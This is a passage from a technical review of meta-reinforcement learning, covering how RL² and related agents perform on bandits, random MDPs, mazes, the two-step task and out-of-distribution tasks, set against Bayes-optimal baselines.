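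| 500 | 5 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 406.7 | 405.8 | 380.6 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 437.8 | 429.5 | 438.9 | 437.1 | 395.0 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 437.6 | 457.6 | 402.8 | 438.9 |

The greedy algorithm always pulls the arm with the best average so far. Optimistic Thompson sampling draws several samples from the belief and keeps the most favourable. RL² has the highest or joint-highest score in five of the nine settings, all with 10 or 100 pulls. At 500 pulls it scores below the Gittins index in every case, and the gap is widest with 50 arms.

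RL² did not beat the Bayes-optimal policy on the ten-pull trials, even where it scored higher than the Gittins index. The index is optimal for trials that never end, whereas an agent trained on trials of exactly ten pulls can learn to stop exploring as the end approaches. With 1,000 problems per setting, a difference of 0.1 in a total of about 7 is also roughly the size of the sampling error. The ten-pull settings hardly separate good algorithms from bad ones either. With five arms, the greedy algorithm scores 6.6, the same as the Gittins index, so we can't tell from a score of 6.7 whether an RL² agent explores well or hardly at all.

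Thompson sampling is especially easy to beat when there are many arms and few pulls. With 50 arms and 100 pulls, it earned 64.5 and the greedy algorithm earned 78.0, because Thompson sampling uses much of the trial to try arms that it has no time left to exploit.

In the longest trials (500 pulls) with 50 arms, RL² earned 95% of the Gittins method's reward but had nearly twice its regret. The best of 50 arms yields about 0.98 per pull on average, so an agent that knew the best arm from the start would earn about 490. The Gittins method falls short of that by about 26 and RL² by about 51.

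### Network or training?

Duan and colleagues checked whether the network or its training caused this shortfall by training the same architecture with supervised learning to reproduce the Gittins method's choices. On new problems, the resulting agent matched the Gittins score. A network of this size can therefore carry enough information through 500 pulls and use it well, but RL training had not found weights that do this. Duan and colleagues concluded that there was room for better outer-loop algorithms.

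The control works because the Gittins method uses only the history available to the network. A network trained to copy it therefore explores about as well as the Gittins method does, whereas one trained to copy an expert with access to the true task would learn only Thompson sampling.

Supervised training also avoids the noise that makes the RL problem hard. It gives the network the right arm at every pull, while RL has to judge each pull by random payouts. If the arms an agent uses pay about 80% of the time, chance alone moves the total of a 500-pull trial by about 9 in either direction, and one well-chosen early pull usually adds far less than that. Variance-reduction methods help but don't remove the problem. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports the same difficulty for language models trained across many bandits, where random payouts make it hard to assign credit to particular actions. One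 remedy it considers is to train on the immediate regret of the chosen arm, which has no payout noise and can be calculated because the designer of a training bandit knows the true probabilities. Another is to base the reward on what UCB would do, but an agent trained this way learns to resemble UCB, so its score is no longer evidence that reward alone produces a good learner.

The training objective may have contributed too. Duan and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per pull during training but scored the agents on undiscounted totals. A payout 100 pulls ahead thus counted for 37% of its value, and one 400 pulls ahead for less than 2%. This gives an agent less reason to search through 50 arms than training on the undiscounted total would. The result of the imitation control is consistent with both this explanation and a weak optimizer, because imitation bypasses both the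 RL algorithm and its discount.

### Two arms, and the choice of runs

Wang and colleagues measured regret on the two-armed, 100-pull bandit described earlier. Their agents did better than Thompson sampling and UCB but worse than the Gittins index. These scores depended on learning within the trial, since the agents did no better than chance without the reward input. The Gittins index is proven optimal only for the infinite-horizon discounted case, though Wang and colleagues call it Bayes-optimal for a finite horizon. The true optimum for 100 pulls may therefore be slightly better than the Gittins line in their plot, and the agents slightly further from optimal than the plot shows.

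Wang and colleagues' agents lost to the Gittins index with two arms, which is a little surprising because Duan and colleagues' agents slightly outperformed it with five. The amount of training may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained for 20,000 trials, or 2 million pulls. Duan and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 updates with a batch size of 250,000, or up to 250 million pulls if the batch size counts pulls. The networks, outer-loop algorithms and versions of the Gittins index also differed, so the cause is unclear from these two results.

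Wang and colleagues plotted regret averaged over the best 5 of 100 randomly chosen settings of the learning rate and discount factor. They picked the five using half of the 300 test trials and plotted their regret on the other half, which prevents lucky test trials from inflating the result. The plot shows what the method can achieve after a search, but not how the other 95 runs performed. In a bandit experiment in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2025), about half of the training runs never reached a strong policy. Claims that RL² is near-optimal on bandits therefore describe its successful runs.

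### Random decision problems

Because a bandit has no states to move between, Duan and colleagues also generated random MDPs with ten states and five actions. Every episode began in the same state and lasted ten steps. The mean reward for each pair of state and action came from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and every set of transition probabilities was equally likely.

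Most of the algorithms compared here extend the bandit algorithms. PSRL is posterior sampling with one draw per episode, and OPSRL is its optimistic variant. UCRL2 plans for an optimistic MDP consistent with the evidence so far, and BEB adds a bonus for state-action pairs the agent has rarely tried.

| Episodes | Greedy | PSRL | Best rival | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 134.8 | 138.1 | 150.2 (BEB) | 156.2 |
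| 25 | 368.8 | 408.8 | 427.8 (BEB) | 445.7 |
| 50 | 769.3 | 904.4 | 930.7 (OPSRL) | 936.1 |
| 75 | 1172.9 | 1417.1 | 1449.2 (OPSRL) | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 1578.5 | 1939.5 | 1973.9 (OPSRL) | 1913.7 |

RL² leads by 4% at 10 and 25 episodes, is about level at 50, and is 3% behind at 100. Duan and colleagues explain the early lead by the shortage of data. An MDP of this size has 50 unknown mean rewards and 450 free transition probabilities, and ten episodes provide only 100 steps. That is too few for algorithms that try to learn the whole MDP, while a network trained for exactly this horizon can reach a decent policy sooner. Duan and colleagues attribute the later reversal to a harder outer-loop problem, as with the bandits.

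The MDP comparison is weaker evidence about Bayes-optimality than the bandit table, because nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal score for MDPs of this size and none of the other algorithms is optimal over ten episodes. The trained agent's higher scores show that it found a better short-horizon strategy than several good general ones, but not how much more reward a Bayes-optimal agent would have earned.

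### Mazes without a yardstick

Duan and colleagues had no hand-designed algorithm to compare against on the maze task, so they compared the agent's performance across episodes. The agent saw only camera images, received +1 for reaching the target, and lost 0.04 per step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. They trained it on 1,000 combinations of layout and target position on a 5 × 5 grid, with two episodes of up to 250 steps in each maze, and tested it on 1,000 other combinations.

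On the small mazes, successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of mazes, the second run was no longer than the first. The agent reached the target more than 99% of the time in both episodes, so the improvement was in speed. On 9 × 9 mazes, which the agent had not trained on, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8, and the second run was no longer than the first in 71.4% of them.

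Duan and colleagues also ran the agent for five episodes, although it had trained on only two. In the small mazes, the average rose to 42.6 steps in the third episode and 43.9 in the fifth. The agent kept most of its gains but stopped improving, whereas a learner that simply remembered the route would not have slowed down. These results come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly between runs that differed only in their initial weights.

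The falling step count is good evidence that the agent uses information from the first episode in the second. It doesn't measure how efficiently the agent searched in the first episode, because there is no figure for an optimal search to compare it with.

### Recurrent networks as a baseline

For several years after 2016, designers of new meta-RL methods usually compared them with a recurrent agent, which usually lost. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argued that the recurrent agents lost because they were poorly implemented. They tuned recurrent agents on 21 environments that earlier researchers had used to demonstrate specialised methods, and the agents did at least as well as those methods in 18. The environments covered several kinds of problem with hidden information, including meta-RL.

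The important details were mundane. The policy and the value estimate needed separate recurrent networks, because in a shared one the value estimate's error signal seemed to overwhelm the policy's. Giving the agent past rewards as input raised its score by a factor of 1.3 on a walking robot whose velocity it couldn't see. Replacing one modern RL algorithm with another raised the score by a factor of 6.8 on a four-legged robot. The best length of history to train on varied by task, with no general rule. A recurrent agent's low score may therefore reflect its outer loop more than the limits of learning in hidden state. This agrees with Duan and colleagues' imitation control.

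The meta-RL part of this evidence was mixed. The tuned agent lost to VariBAD, which adds a separate training objective for inferring the task, on two tasks where a simulated robot must find out which way to run. In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) objected that Ni and colleagues had compared their agent with only one specialised meta-RL method and had spent more computation on tuning the recurrent networks than on tuning that method. They ran their own comparison and gave every method the same tuning budget of five learning rates with three training runs each.

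In their tests, the plain recurrent agent, which they describe as equivalent to RL², was weak, but a small change made it the strongest method overall. The change was to use a recurrent hypernetwork, in which the recurrent network outputs the weights of a second network that chooses the action from the current state. The trained weights stay fixed during a trial, as before, while the second network's weights change. Those weights are activations of the first network, much as in the construction that Younger and colleagues sketched in 2001.

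The recurrent hypernetwork earned the highest returns on three grid-world tasks and on three of four simulated-robot tasks, leading by a wide margin on two of the robot tasks and narrowly on the third. On the fourth, a walking robot with 65 varying physical parameters, one of the task-inference methods scored slightly higher. Part of the hypernetwork's gain came from showing the policy the current state a second time, but on most tasks that did not account for all of it.

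In one of the grid worlds, the agent sees the goal's position at the first step of each episode and then has to remember it. Beck and colleagues designed this grid world to favour methods that train the memory directly to identify the task. The recurrent hypernetwork, trained on reward alone, still learned fastest.

These studies rank trained systems against each other. None of the robot tasks has a known optimal score, so a method can score highest on the benchmark and still be far from Bayes-optimal.

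### Long trials after 2016

Better networks and better RL algorithms have not removed the shortfall on long trials. In *RL³*, Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023) repeated Duan and colleagues' experiments on five-armed bandits and random MDPs with an improved RL². They used a newer training algorithm and replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, which looks back over the recorded history instead of compressing it into a hidden state. On the bandits, this agent earned 76.9 over 100 pulls and 392.1 over 500, compared with 78.7 and 401.6 for the original agent on different test problems.

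Bhatia and colleagues compared this agent with one that received extra inputs. Within each trial, a conventional RL algorithm estimated the MDP from the steps so far and calculated the value of each action. The network received these values, along with counts of how often the agent had tried each action. On the random MDPs, the two agents performed about equally in trials of up to 500 steps. In longer trials, the agent with the extra inputs earned a growing share of what an agent that knew the MDP would earn, while the improved RL²'s share fell. Both agents used the same outer-loop algorithm, so the network's difficulty in turning a long history into useful estimates must explain part of the gap. This doesn't contradict the imitation control, which concerned bandits, because a few counts summarise a bandit's history, while the belief about a ten-state MDP is much larger.

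The bandit results in the same paper show that a score is weak evidence of the mechanism behind it. Bhatia and colleagues also trained a memoryless network that saw only each arm's estimated value and pull count. It scored 75.2 over 100 pulls and 391.75 over 500, close to the transformer that read the whole history. For arms of this kind, those numbers are a sufficient statistic, so theory predicts equal scores whether the counting happens inside the network or outside it.

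De Vries and colleagues offer a possible reason for the trouble with long trials. They treated a trained recurrent agent's hidden state as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution and estimated how uncertain its internal representation of the task was. The distributions were narrow, as if the agent were sure of the task, but they did not settle as evidence accumulated. Such an agent would gain less and less from extra steps. The finding depends on their assumption about what the hidden state represents, and they acknowledge that this assumption is an imperfect fit for a network trained without a Bayesian objective. Recurrent agents also often earn more reward than agents trained to represent the whole belief, so this overconfidence need not lower scores much on short benchmarks.

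Similarly, Hoppmann and Scholz report in a 2026 survey of the field that RL² is Bayes-optimal on simple bandits but performs poorly after long adaptation on simulated locomotion and on Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks.

On shorter trials, recent agents still beat Thompson sampling. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights on three-armed bandits that each lasted a random number of pulls. On a scale where random play scores 0 and always pulling the best arm scores 1, the agent scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling 0.61 when bandits lasted 30 pulls on average. With an average of 3 pulls, the scores were 0.33 and 0.09. A larger lead at shorter lengths is expected, since Thompson sampling's guarantee applies to the long run. More memory did not clearly help. The agent scored 0.79 with a window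 of 256 tokens and 0.70 with 1,024, and the margins of error overlap.

Rentschler and Roberts then trained the agent to maximize only the payout of the current pull. By the argument for the trial-long objective, this should have removed the reason to explore. The agent's bandit scores hardly fell, and it still began with varied choices and became more consistent as evidence came in. They attribute this to the way a network's output can vary almost randomly with the details of a long history, which imitates Thompson sampling while the evidence is thin. The agent also learned from records of random pulls, so it never had to discover for itself that trying other arms was worthwhile. On a grid world, where finding the goal requires planning, the same change cut the score from 0.67 to 0.41. On the bandit, an agent that plans its exploration and one that explores by accident can earn the same reward.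 Telling them apart requires comparing their individual choices with the exact solution, as Mikulik and colleagues did on fourteen tasks.

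## Experiments that change the family of training tasks

Training agents on different families of tasks is a stronger test of how they learn than measuring their scores on a single family. If an RL² agent's hidden state runs an algorithm fitted to a prior over its training tasks, the same network should learn differently when the same outer loop trains it on other tasks, and it should do badly when a regularity from training no longer holds. Wang and colleagues tested this in most of their 2016 experiments by choosing tasks with a known structure and checking whether the agents used it.

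### Linked arms

Wang and colleagues trained agents on five families of two-armed bandits, with 100 pulls per trial. In the first family, each arm's payout probability is drawn independently from the range 0 to 1. In the other four, the two probabilities always add up to 1, so pulling one arm also gives evidence about the other. One of these four allows any such pair. The other three each use a single pair, either 0.9 and 0.1 (easy), 0.75 and 0.25 (medium) or 0.6 and 0.4 (hard), and the arm with the higher value is chosen at random in each trial. The researchers then tested every agent on all five families.

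Agents trained on any of the linked families beat the agent trained on independent arms whenever the test arms were linked, but did worse when the test arms were independent. The network, inputs, actions and RL algorithm were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the training tasks.

An agent trained on independent arms explores too much when the arms are linked. After several pulls of arm A, it still treats B as untried and pulls it to learn what it could have inferred from A. An agent trained on linked arms explores too little when the arms are independent. Suppose the arms give a reward with probability 0.7 and 0.9, and the agent starts with the worse one. That arm rewards it most of the time, and the agent takes each win as evidence that the other arm is poor, so it may never try the better one. It then loses an average of 0.2 in reward per pull, or up to 20 over the trial.

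The prior alone, however, can't explain the results of transfer between the linked families. When the arms are linked, both give the same amount of information, so the agent has no reason to explore. The Bayes-optimal agent adds up the wins on A and the losses on B, subtracts the losses on A and the wins on B, and pulls A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. This rule is optimal in all four linked families, because they differ in how sure the agent should be, which doesn't affect its choice.

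| Linked family | Lead needed to be 90% sure of the better arm | Regret of the optimal rule over 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (0.9 and 0.1) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Medium (0.75 and 0.25) | 2 | 1.0 |
| Hard (0.6 and 0.4) | 6 | 2.3 |

An agent that had learned the optimal rule in one linked family should therefore lose nothing in the others. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on the easy or medium family did well on the family with any linked pair, and on the hard family they matched or slightly beat the agents trained there. Agents trained on the hard family, however, did poorly on the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the hard family may produce an algorithm more constrained by prior knowledge, perhaps because the original problem is so difficult to solve. The difficulty of the problem fits the calculation better than the constraint from prior knowledge does. In the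 hard family, the right arm gives only 0.2 more reward per pull on average than the wrong one, so the training signal is weak. The lead after 100 pulls is usually near 20 in the hard family, compared with 80 in the easy family, so an agent trained on the hard family may reach memory states in an easy trial that it never visited in training.

The agents trained on linked arms scored about as well on those arms as the Gittins index. The index is a weaker benchmark there than on independent arms, because it is not optimal when the arms are linked.

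These plots show the best 5 of 100 settings, as in the earlier bandit experiment, so it helps that a second group has repeated the comparison. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) ran the same five-by-five grid, with three training runs per setting, in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*. Their outer loop used evolution strategies, which try many random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score well. Their recurrent agent reproduced Wang and colleagues' average performance, so the pattern doesn't depend on the outer-loop algorithm.

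### Paying for information

An agent can exploit linked arms while always pulling whichever arm looks better, but in the eleven-armed bandit described earlier, it has to give up reward on the first pull to learn which arm pays 5. Pulling the eleventh arm first is the wrong choice only when a single pull remains. With two pulls, it earns 5.55 on average, against 3.2 for trying the ten candidate arms in turn.

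Discounting does not remove the advantage. Wang and colleagues trained these agents with a discount factor of 0.8. Over five pulls, the discounted return is then about 12.4 for pulling the informative arm first and about 6.8 for trying the candidate arms in turn.

Neither of the standard algorithms used the eleventh arm as the trained agent did. Wang and colleagues gave Thompson sampling the true prior, but it picks only arms that could be the best one, and the eleventh arm never is. It searched through the other ten instead, which earns 11 on average against the trained agent's 20.55. UCB did worse because it repeats no arm until it has tried them all, even after finding the reward of 5. This yields about 7 over five pulls.

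The comparison shows that the outer loop can find a strategy that gives up reward for information when the training tasks make that worthwhile. It does not always do so, since RL² failed on a later task with an informative arm. Wang and colleagues also made the problem easier by encoding the last reward with a separate input for each possible value, so the network did not have to learn to read small differences in a single number.

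### Payouts that change during the trial

In the next experiment, the two arms are again linked, but their payout probabilities change within a trial. The better arm changes rarely in some trials and often in others, and the agent gets no signal of which kind of trial it is in. When payouts change often, old results soon become irrelevant, so a good learner gives recent results more weight.

A standard way to describe this weighting is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on animal conditioning. After each reward r, the learner updates its estimate V of the arm's value:

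V ← V + α · (r − V)

The learning rate α sets the weight of the latest result. With α = 0.5, the last result makes up half of the estimate and the one before it a quarter. With α = 0.1, results more than ten pulls old still make up about a third.

Wang and colleagues report that the trained network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla–Wagner learner with the best fixed learning rate (0.5). The comparison with Thompson sampling is weaker than it looks because their version assumed that payouts drift gradually and at the same speed in every trial, whereas the payouts in their example trials jump, at two different rates.

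They then checked whether the network changed its learning rate. They grouped trials into blocks of ten with the same volatility, fitted Rescorla–Wagner models to the agent's choices, and compared the models, penalizing extra parameters. A model whose learning rate could differ between blocks described the agent better than one with a fixed rate, and the fitted rate was higher in the volatile blocks. Letting the rate vary gave no benefit when they applied the same analysis to a simulated learner with a fixed rate, so the method did not create the effect.

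The weights were identical in both kinds of trial, so the agent must have inferred the volatility from its rewards and kept some trace of it in its hidden state. But α is a parameter of the model that the researchers fitted, not of the agent itself. Adding a parameter for occasional random choices improved the fit further, and Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the network does not follow the Rescorla–Wagner rule exactly. A Bayesian learner that tracked both the better arm and the rate of change would also appear to raise its learning rate in volatile trials, but Wang and colleagues did not compare the agent with one.

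### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free learners from model-based ones. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and raises it when a reward follows. A model-based learner knows where its actions tend to lead and uses this to work out their values when it chooses.

In Wang and colleagues' version, a trial consists of ten two-step episodes. From the start state, action 1 leads to state X with probability 0.75 and otherwise to state Y. Action 2 has the opposite probabilities. One of the two states pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better state varies at random between trials, but the transition probabilities never change.

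A reward after a rare transition helps distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the agent takes action 1, makes the unlikely transition to Y and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner now rates action 1 more highly and tends to repeat it. A model-based learner infers that Y is probably the better state and switches to action 2, which usually leads there. If this was the first episode, Y is the better state with probability 0.9, so action 2 now has a 66% chance of a reward and action 1 has a 34% chance.

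The trained network switched in such cases, and its pattern of repeating and switching matched the model-based prediction. This seems surprising because the algorithm that trained its weights was model-free.

The training task had to give model-based learners more reward than model-free ones, because an agent trained on reward alone would otherwise have no reason to become model-based. In the original two-step task, the reward probabilities of the second-stage choices drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports that simulated planners get no more reward there than model-free learners. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) found the same, with the model-based learner rewarded in 55.7% of episodes and the model-free one in 55.8%. In a simplified version with larger differences in reward probability, similar to the one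 Wang and colleagues used, the model-based learner was rewarded in 64.9% of episodes and the model-free one in 59.4%.

However, choices in the simplified version are harder to interpret. Akam and colleagues showed two ways a learner that never plans can look model-based in this version.

The usual analysis, which measures how often the learner repeats a choice after each combination of reward and transition, can make a learner that does not plan look like a planner. A learner whose values strongly favour the better action will usually choose it and then repeat it, whatever the latest result. Rewards after common transitions are also more frequent when the learner has chosen the better action, and so are rare transitions without a reward. The learner therefore tends to repeat its choice after these events, as a planner would. Akam and colleagues removed this false effect from most of their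 simulations by adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

The other problem is that a learner can represent the task differently. Akam and colleagues simulated a learner that uses the last outcome as a cue. It takes action 1 after a reward in X or no reward in Y, and action 2 after no reward in X or a reward in Y. A second simulated learner keeps a Bayesian estimate of which state is currently better and uses a fixed rule to choose an action from that estimate. The cue-based learner depends only on the previous episode, so an analysis that looks further back can identify it. The Bayesian learner is much harder to detect, because its choices looked almost the same as the planner's and it earned about as much reward. Only a direct comparison of how well the two models fitted the choices could separate them.

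Wang and colleagues cite this work and suspect that their network does something similar, which would agree with the Bayesian account of RL². The belief in this family is a single number, the probability that X is the better state. Since the transition probabilities are the same in all training trials, the outer loop can store the best action for each belief in the weights, and the agent would then not need to plan. The model-based pattern is evidence that the network has learned the structure of its training family, but other evidence is needed to show that a trained agent searches ahead when it chooses.

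Neuroscientists have since developed a stricter version of the task. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the transition probabilities also reverse occasionally, so the state where rewards occurred no longer has a lasting link to the right first action. This rules out the simple habits in animals, but it would be less decisive for an RL² agent trained on many such reversals. The agent could keep beliefs about which state is better and which action leads there, and its weights could store the right action for each of the four combinations.

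### One-shot learning with unfamiliar pictures

The most demanding experiment was based on a 1949 study by the psychologist Harry Harlow. He repeatedly offered a monkey a choice between two objects, one of which always covered food, and changed their left-right positions at random. After a set number of choices, he replaced the objects with a new pair. Experienced monkeys guessed on the first choice with each new pair and then chose correctly every time.

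Wang and colleagues turned this into a visual task. The agent saw an 84 × 84 pixel image of a simulated screen and moved its gaze left or right. In each episode it first had to look at a cross in the centre, for a reward of 0.2, and then at one of two photographs, for a reward of 1 or −1. A trial had up to ten episodes with the same two photographs in shuffled positions. The photographs came from a set of 1,000 during training and from a different set of 1,000 at test.

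The best agents behaved like Harlow's monkeys, choosing the rewarded photograph on every episode from the second onwards. Their first choice can't be better than chance, so the highest reward an agent can expect from its ten choices is 9. The inference is the simplest form of the one in the linked bandits. One photograph always pays and the other never does, so the first outcome, right or wrong, shows which is which. The difficult part is connecting that outcome to a picture the network has never seen before, and keeping the connection while it looks away, finds the cross and sees the pictures in new places.

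Many training runs did not learn the one-shot strategy. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with 100 random seeds, which fix the starting weights and other chance elements of a run, using the best settings they had found. With a single LSTM, 26% of the runs reached the ceiling, compared with 43% with two stacked LSTMs. The runs of each network differed only in their seeds. Their plot of progress during training averages the best 40 of the 100 runs. The prior supplied by the training tasks determines which algorithm would be best, but whether a run finds that algorithm depends partly on chance.

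### Outside the training family

The held-out photographs were new, but the rule was the same as in training. The theory does not guarantee that an RL² agent will adapt when the rule itself changes, as the earlier example of the unknown arm with a rate of 0.9 showed. Kirsch and colleagues give a simpler case, in which the first of two arms is much better in every training task. An optimally trained agent pulls the first arm from the start and ignores its rewards, so it will never adapt if the second arm is better at test.

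A learning algorithm is called consistent if it finds the best solution to any task, given unlimited data and certain other assumptions. Researchers usually count MAML as consistent because it adapts by gradient descent, and RL² as inconsistent because nothing guarantees that its hidden state can represent an unfamiliar task or that its frozen weights would respond to it correctly. In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) point out that these labels are partly a convention, since deep RL algorithms generally lack such guarantees too, so they measured what happens in practice.

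Their score compares an agent that was trained on one family and then adapted to a task outside it with a fresh network trained only on that task:

score = (return after adaptation − return of an untrained network) / (return of the fresh network after training − return of an untrained network)

A score of 1 means that the adapted agent did as well as the fresh one, 0 means it did only as well as an untrained network, and a negative score means it did worse than the untrained network. Xiong and colleagues tested RL² and VariBAD both with frozen weights, so that only the memory changed, and with gradient descent continuing to change all the weights on the new task.

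| Agent | Navigation | Navigation, sparse reward | Running at a set speed | From set speed to direction | Between two robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², frozen weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², continued training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, frozen weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, continued training | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

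In the navigation tasks, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a goal on its edge. Training goals lie in one quarter of the circle and test goals in another. In the running tasks, a simulated two-legged robot has to reach a target speed outside the range it trained on, or run as far as possible in a given direction. The last column shows transfer between this robot and one with four legs.

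The frozen RL² agent hardly adapted. Its navigation score of −0.49 was worse than an untrained network's, presumably because it kept heading for the quarter where the goals used to be. On the running task, both frozen agents adapted only to small changes in target speed.

These scores can't be used to compare speed of learning, because the frozen agents had a few episodes on each new task, whereas the gradient-trained ones had between 2 and 10 million steps. Continued training of RL² and VariBAD on the navigation tasks was often slower than training from scratch, so their original training was a handicap there. Xiong and colleagues also reset the hidden state before every episode when they continued to train RL², so it could carry learning from one episode to the next only in its weights, and not in its hidden state as it was designed to.

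The sparse-reward column shows that a theoretical guarantee can fail in practice. Here the agent gets no reward until it is close to the goal. MAML explored only the part of the circle it had learned to explore and never found a reward, so its gradients were exactly zero and it learned nothing. VariBAD with frozen weights also followed its old path. Once gradient descent began to change its other components, its movements became more random, and it sometimes ended up in the right quarter. Xiong and colleagues attribute this advantage to side effects of the weight updates, so it is hardly a reliable way to explore.

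Continued training on several tasks from the new family raised RL²'s scores on other tasks from that family to 0.84, 0.71, 0.98 and 1.04 in the first four columns. In the last it scored 0.35. This training in effect replaces the old prior with a new one, and it requires someone to notice that the tasks have changed. Letting the weights change at all times would remove that requirement, but Xiong and colleagues found that it sometimes made performance dip on tasks from the original family.

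A result that Hoppmann and Scholz cite seems to contradict the table. On unfamiliar versions of simulated running tasks, RL² reached a reward of about −150 almost immediately, while MAML never got above −400. The time allowed for adaptation may explain this discrepancy. A frozen RL² agent does all its adapting in the first few episodes, when a slightly wrong policy can outperform one that has barely begun to learn.

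Performance on new tasks also depends on how far they lie from the training family. The agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was nearly perfect on six robot-arm tasks that each vary the details of one skill, such as where an object lies. After training on 45 different tasks, it failed on five that it had never seen. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained language-model agents on four types of household task in a text-based world and tested them on two new types. Agents trained by meta-RL succeeded on 81.0% and 50.2% of the new tasks, respectively, against 58.1% and 36.0% for agents trained by ordinary RL. But the new types were close to the old ones. For example, one asked the agent to cool an object, and it had already learned to heat and clean objects.

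*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds on how badly a meta-RL method can do when test tasks come from a different distribution than training tasks, and applies them to a gradient-based algorithm. Unlike in supervised learning, the analysis has to account for the agent's actions determining the data it learns from. An agent with the wrong prior may never collect the evidence that would correct it, as with MAML on the sparse navigation task.

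### Learned algorithms meant for any task

A learned algorithm would be more useful if it worked on tasks unlike those it trained on, as hand-designed RL algorithms do. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, calls the search for such algorithms general-purpose meta-learning. He places the methods on a scale by how much structure their designers build in. MAML is near the structured end because its inner loop is gradient descent, and RL² is at the other end, where almost everything depends on the training tasks.

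Kirsch and colleagues added structure to RL², starting from the properties that help backpropagation work across many tasks. Backpropagation applies the same update rule to every weight, works for any number of inputs and outputs, and does not depend on their order. A recurrent network has none of these properties. Each hidden unit has its own incoming weights, so training can produce a separate rule for each input and action, such as the rule that arm 1 is the good one.

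They designed an agent called SymLA (for "symmetric learning agents") that has the same three properties without using backpropagation at test time. It replaces each weight of an ordinary one-layer network with a small LSTM. The LSTMs share their trained weights, but each has its own hidden state. They pass messages forwards from the observations and backwards from the actions, and each one also receives the reward. The hidden states start at random values, and the agent learns by changing them.

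Because its shared weights can be copied as often as needed, SymLA can play a bandit with more arms than it trained on. A standard RL² network can't, because it has a fixed number of outputs. SymLA agents trained with eight arms had a regret of 17 over 100 pulls on twelve-armed bandits, the same as agents trained with twelve. Training on two arms alone gave a more specialised algorithm that did badly with more arms.

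RL² and SymLA performed about equally well on three standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. When Kirsch and colleagues shuffled the order of the inputs and actions at test time, RL² failed but SymLA's score did not fall, because SymLA works out in each trial what each input means.

In another test, set in a small grid world, a heart gave a reward of 1 and a trap gave −1. The RL² agent collected hearts from the start of every trial, while SymLA began with rewards near zero and had to learn which object was good. When Kirsch and colleagues swapped the rewards, SymLA learned the new rule in the same way, but RL² kept collecting hearts, which now gave −1. RL² is the better agent when hearts are always good, as they were in all the tasks it was trained on. SymLA gets less reward early in a trial because it does not assume that hearts are good.

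SymLA also learned to balance the pole after training only on a grid world in which the agent moves towards a target, while RL² did not. Kirsch and colleagues helped this transfer by randomly mixing the grid world's inputs during training, so that the network saw continuous values like those of the cart. SymLA is also 256 times slower than RL², because it has as many LSTMs as RL² has weights and each LSTM has 16 hidden units.

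Built-in symmetry and a wider training distribution can partly replace each other. If an RL² agent trained on bandits with the good arm in every position, training would not reward a preference for the first arm. Kirsch describes later experiments that rely on the training data instead of built-in structure. As the variety of training tasks grew, transformers moved from memorising tasks to identifying which known task they were in, and then to general-purpose learning. A large memory was important for this.

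Other researchers let the agent's weights change and learn only parts of the outer algorithm, such as the rule that turns a gradient into a weight update. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of finding such parts: training neural networks directly, training other networks or fitting formulas to copy those networks, and asking a language model, o3-mini, to write new algorithms in code.

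The trade-off between specialising and generalising appeared here too. Among learned replacements for one term in Proximal Policy Optimization, the language model's two versions did worst on the training environments and best on new ones. Both closely resembled the original algorithm, which was the starting point for the search. A trained recurrent network that computes weight updates did well but overfitted to its training environments. The language model's alternative did better on new environments and was very similar to Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimizer.

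Some of the language model's advantage came from Goldie and colleagues tuning the learning rate of its algorithms for each environment. They also trained each network only once, so chance may have affected the rankings. The language model needed a good existing algorithm to start from, and it failed badly on a memoryless version of the update rule with many inputs. Only the trained networks could use all of those inputs well.

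## Comparing hidden states with exact Bayesian beliefs

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred the learned algorithm from an agent's choices and scores. According to the theory, the hidden state of an ideally trained agent must also hold at least as much of the Bayesian belief as good choices require. Researchers test this by comparing a network's activations with the exact belief, which they can calculate only for small tasks. The comparison is hard even there, because the belief about a two-armed bandit is four counts, while the memory of one of the trained networks is 512 unlabelled numbers.

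### Mapping one machine onto another

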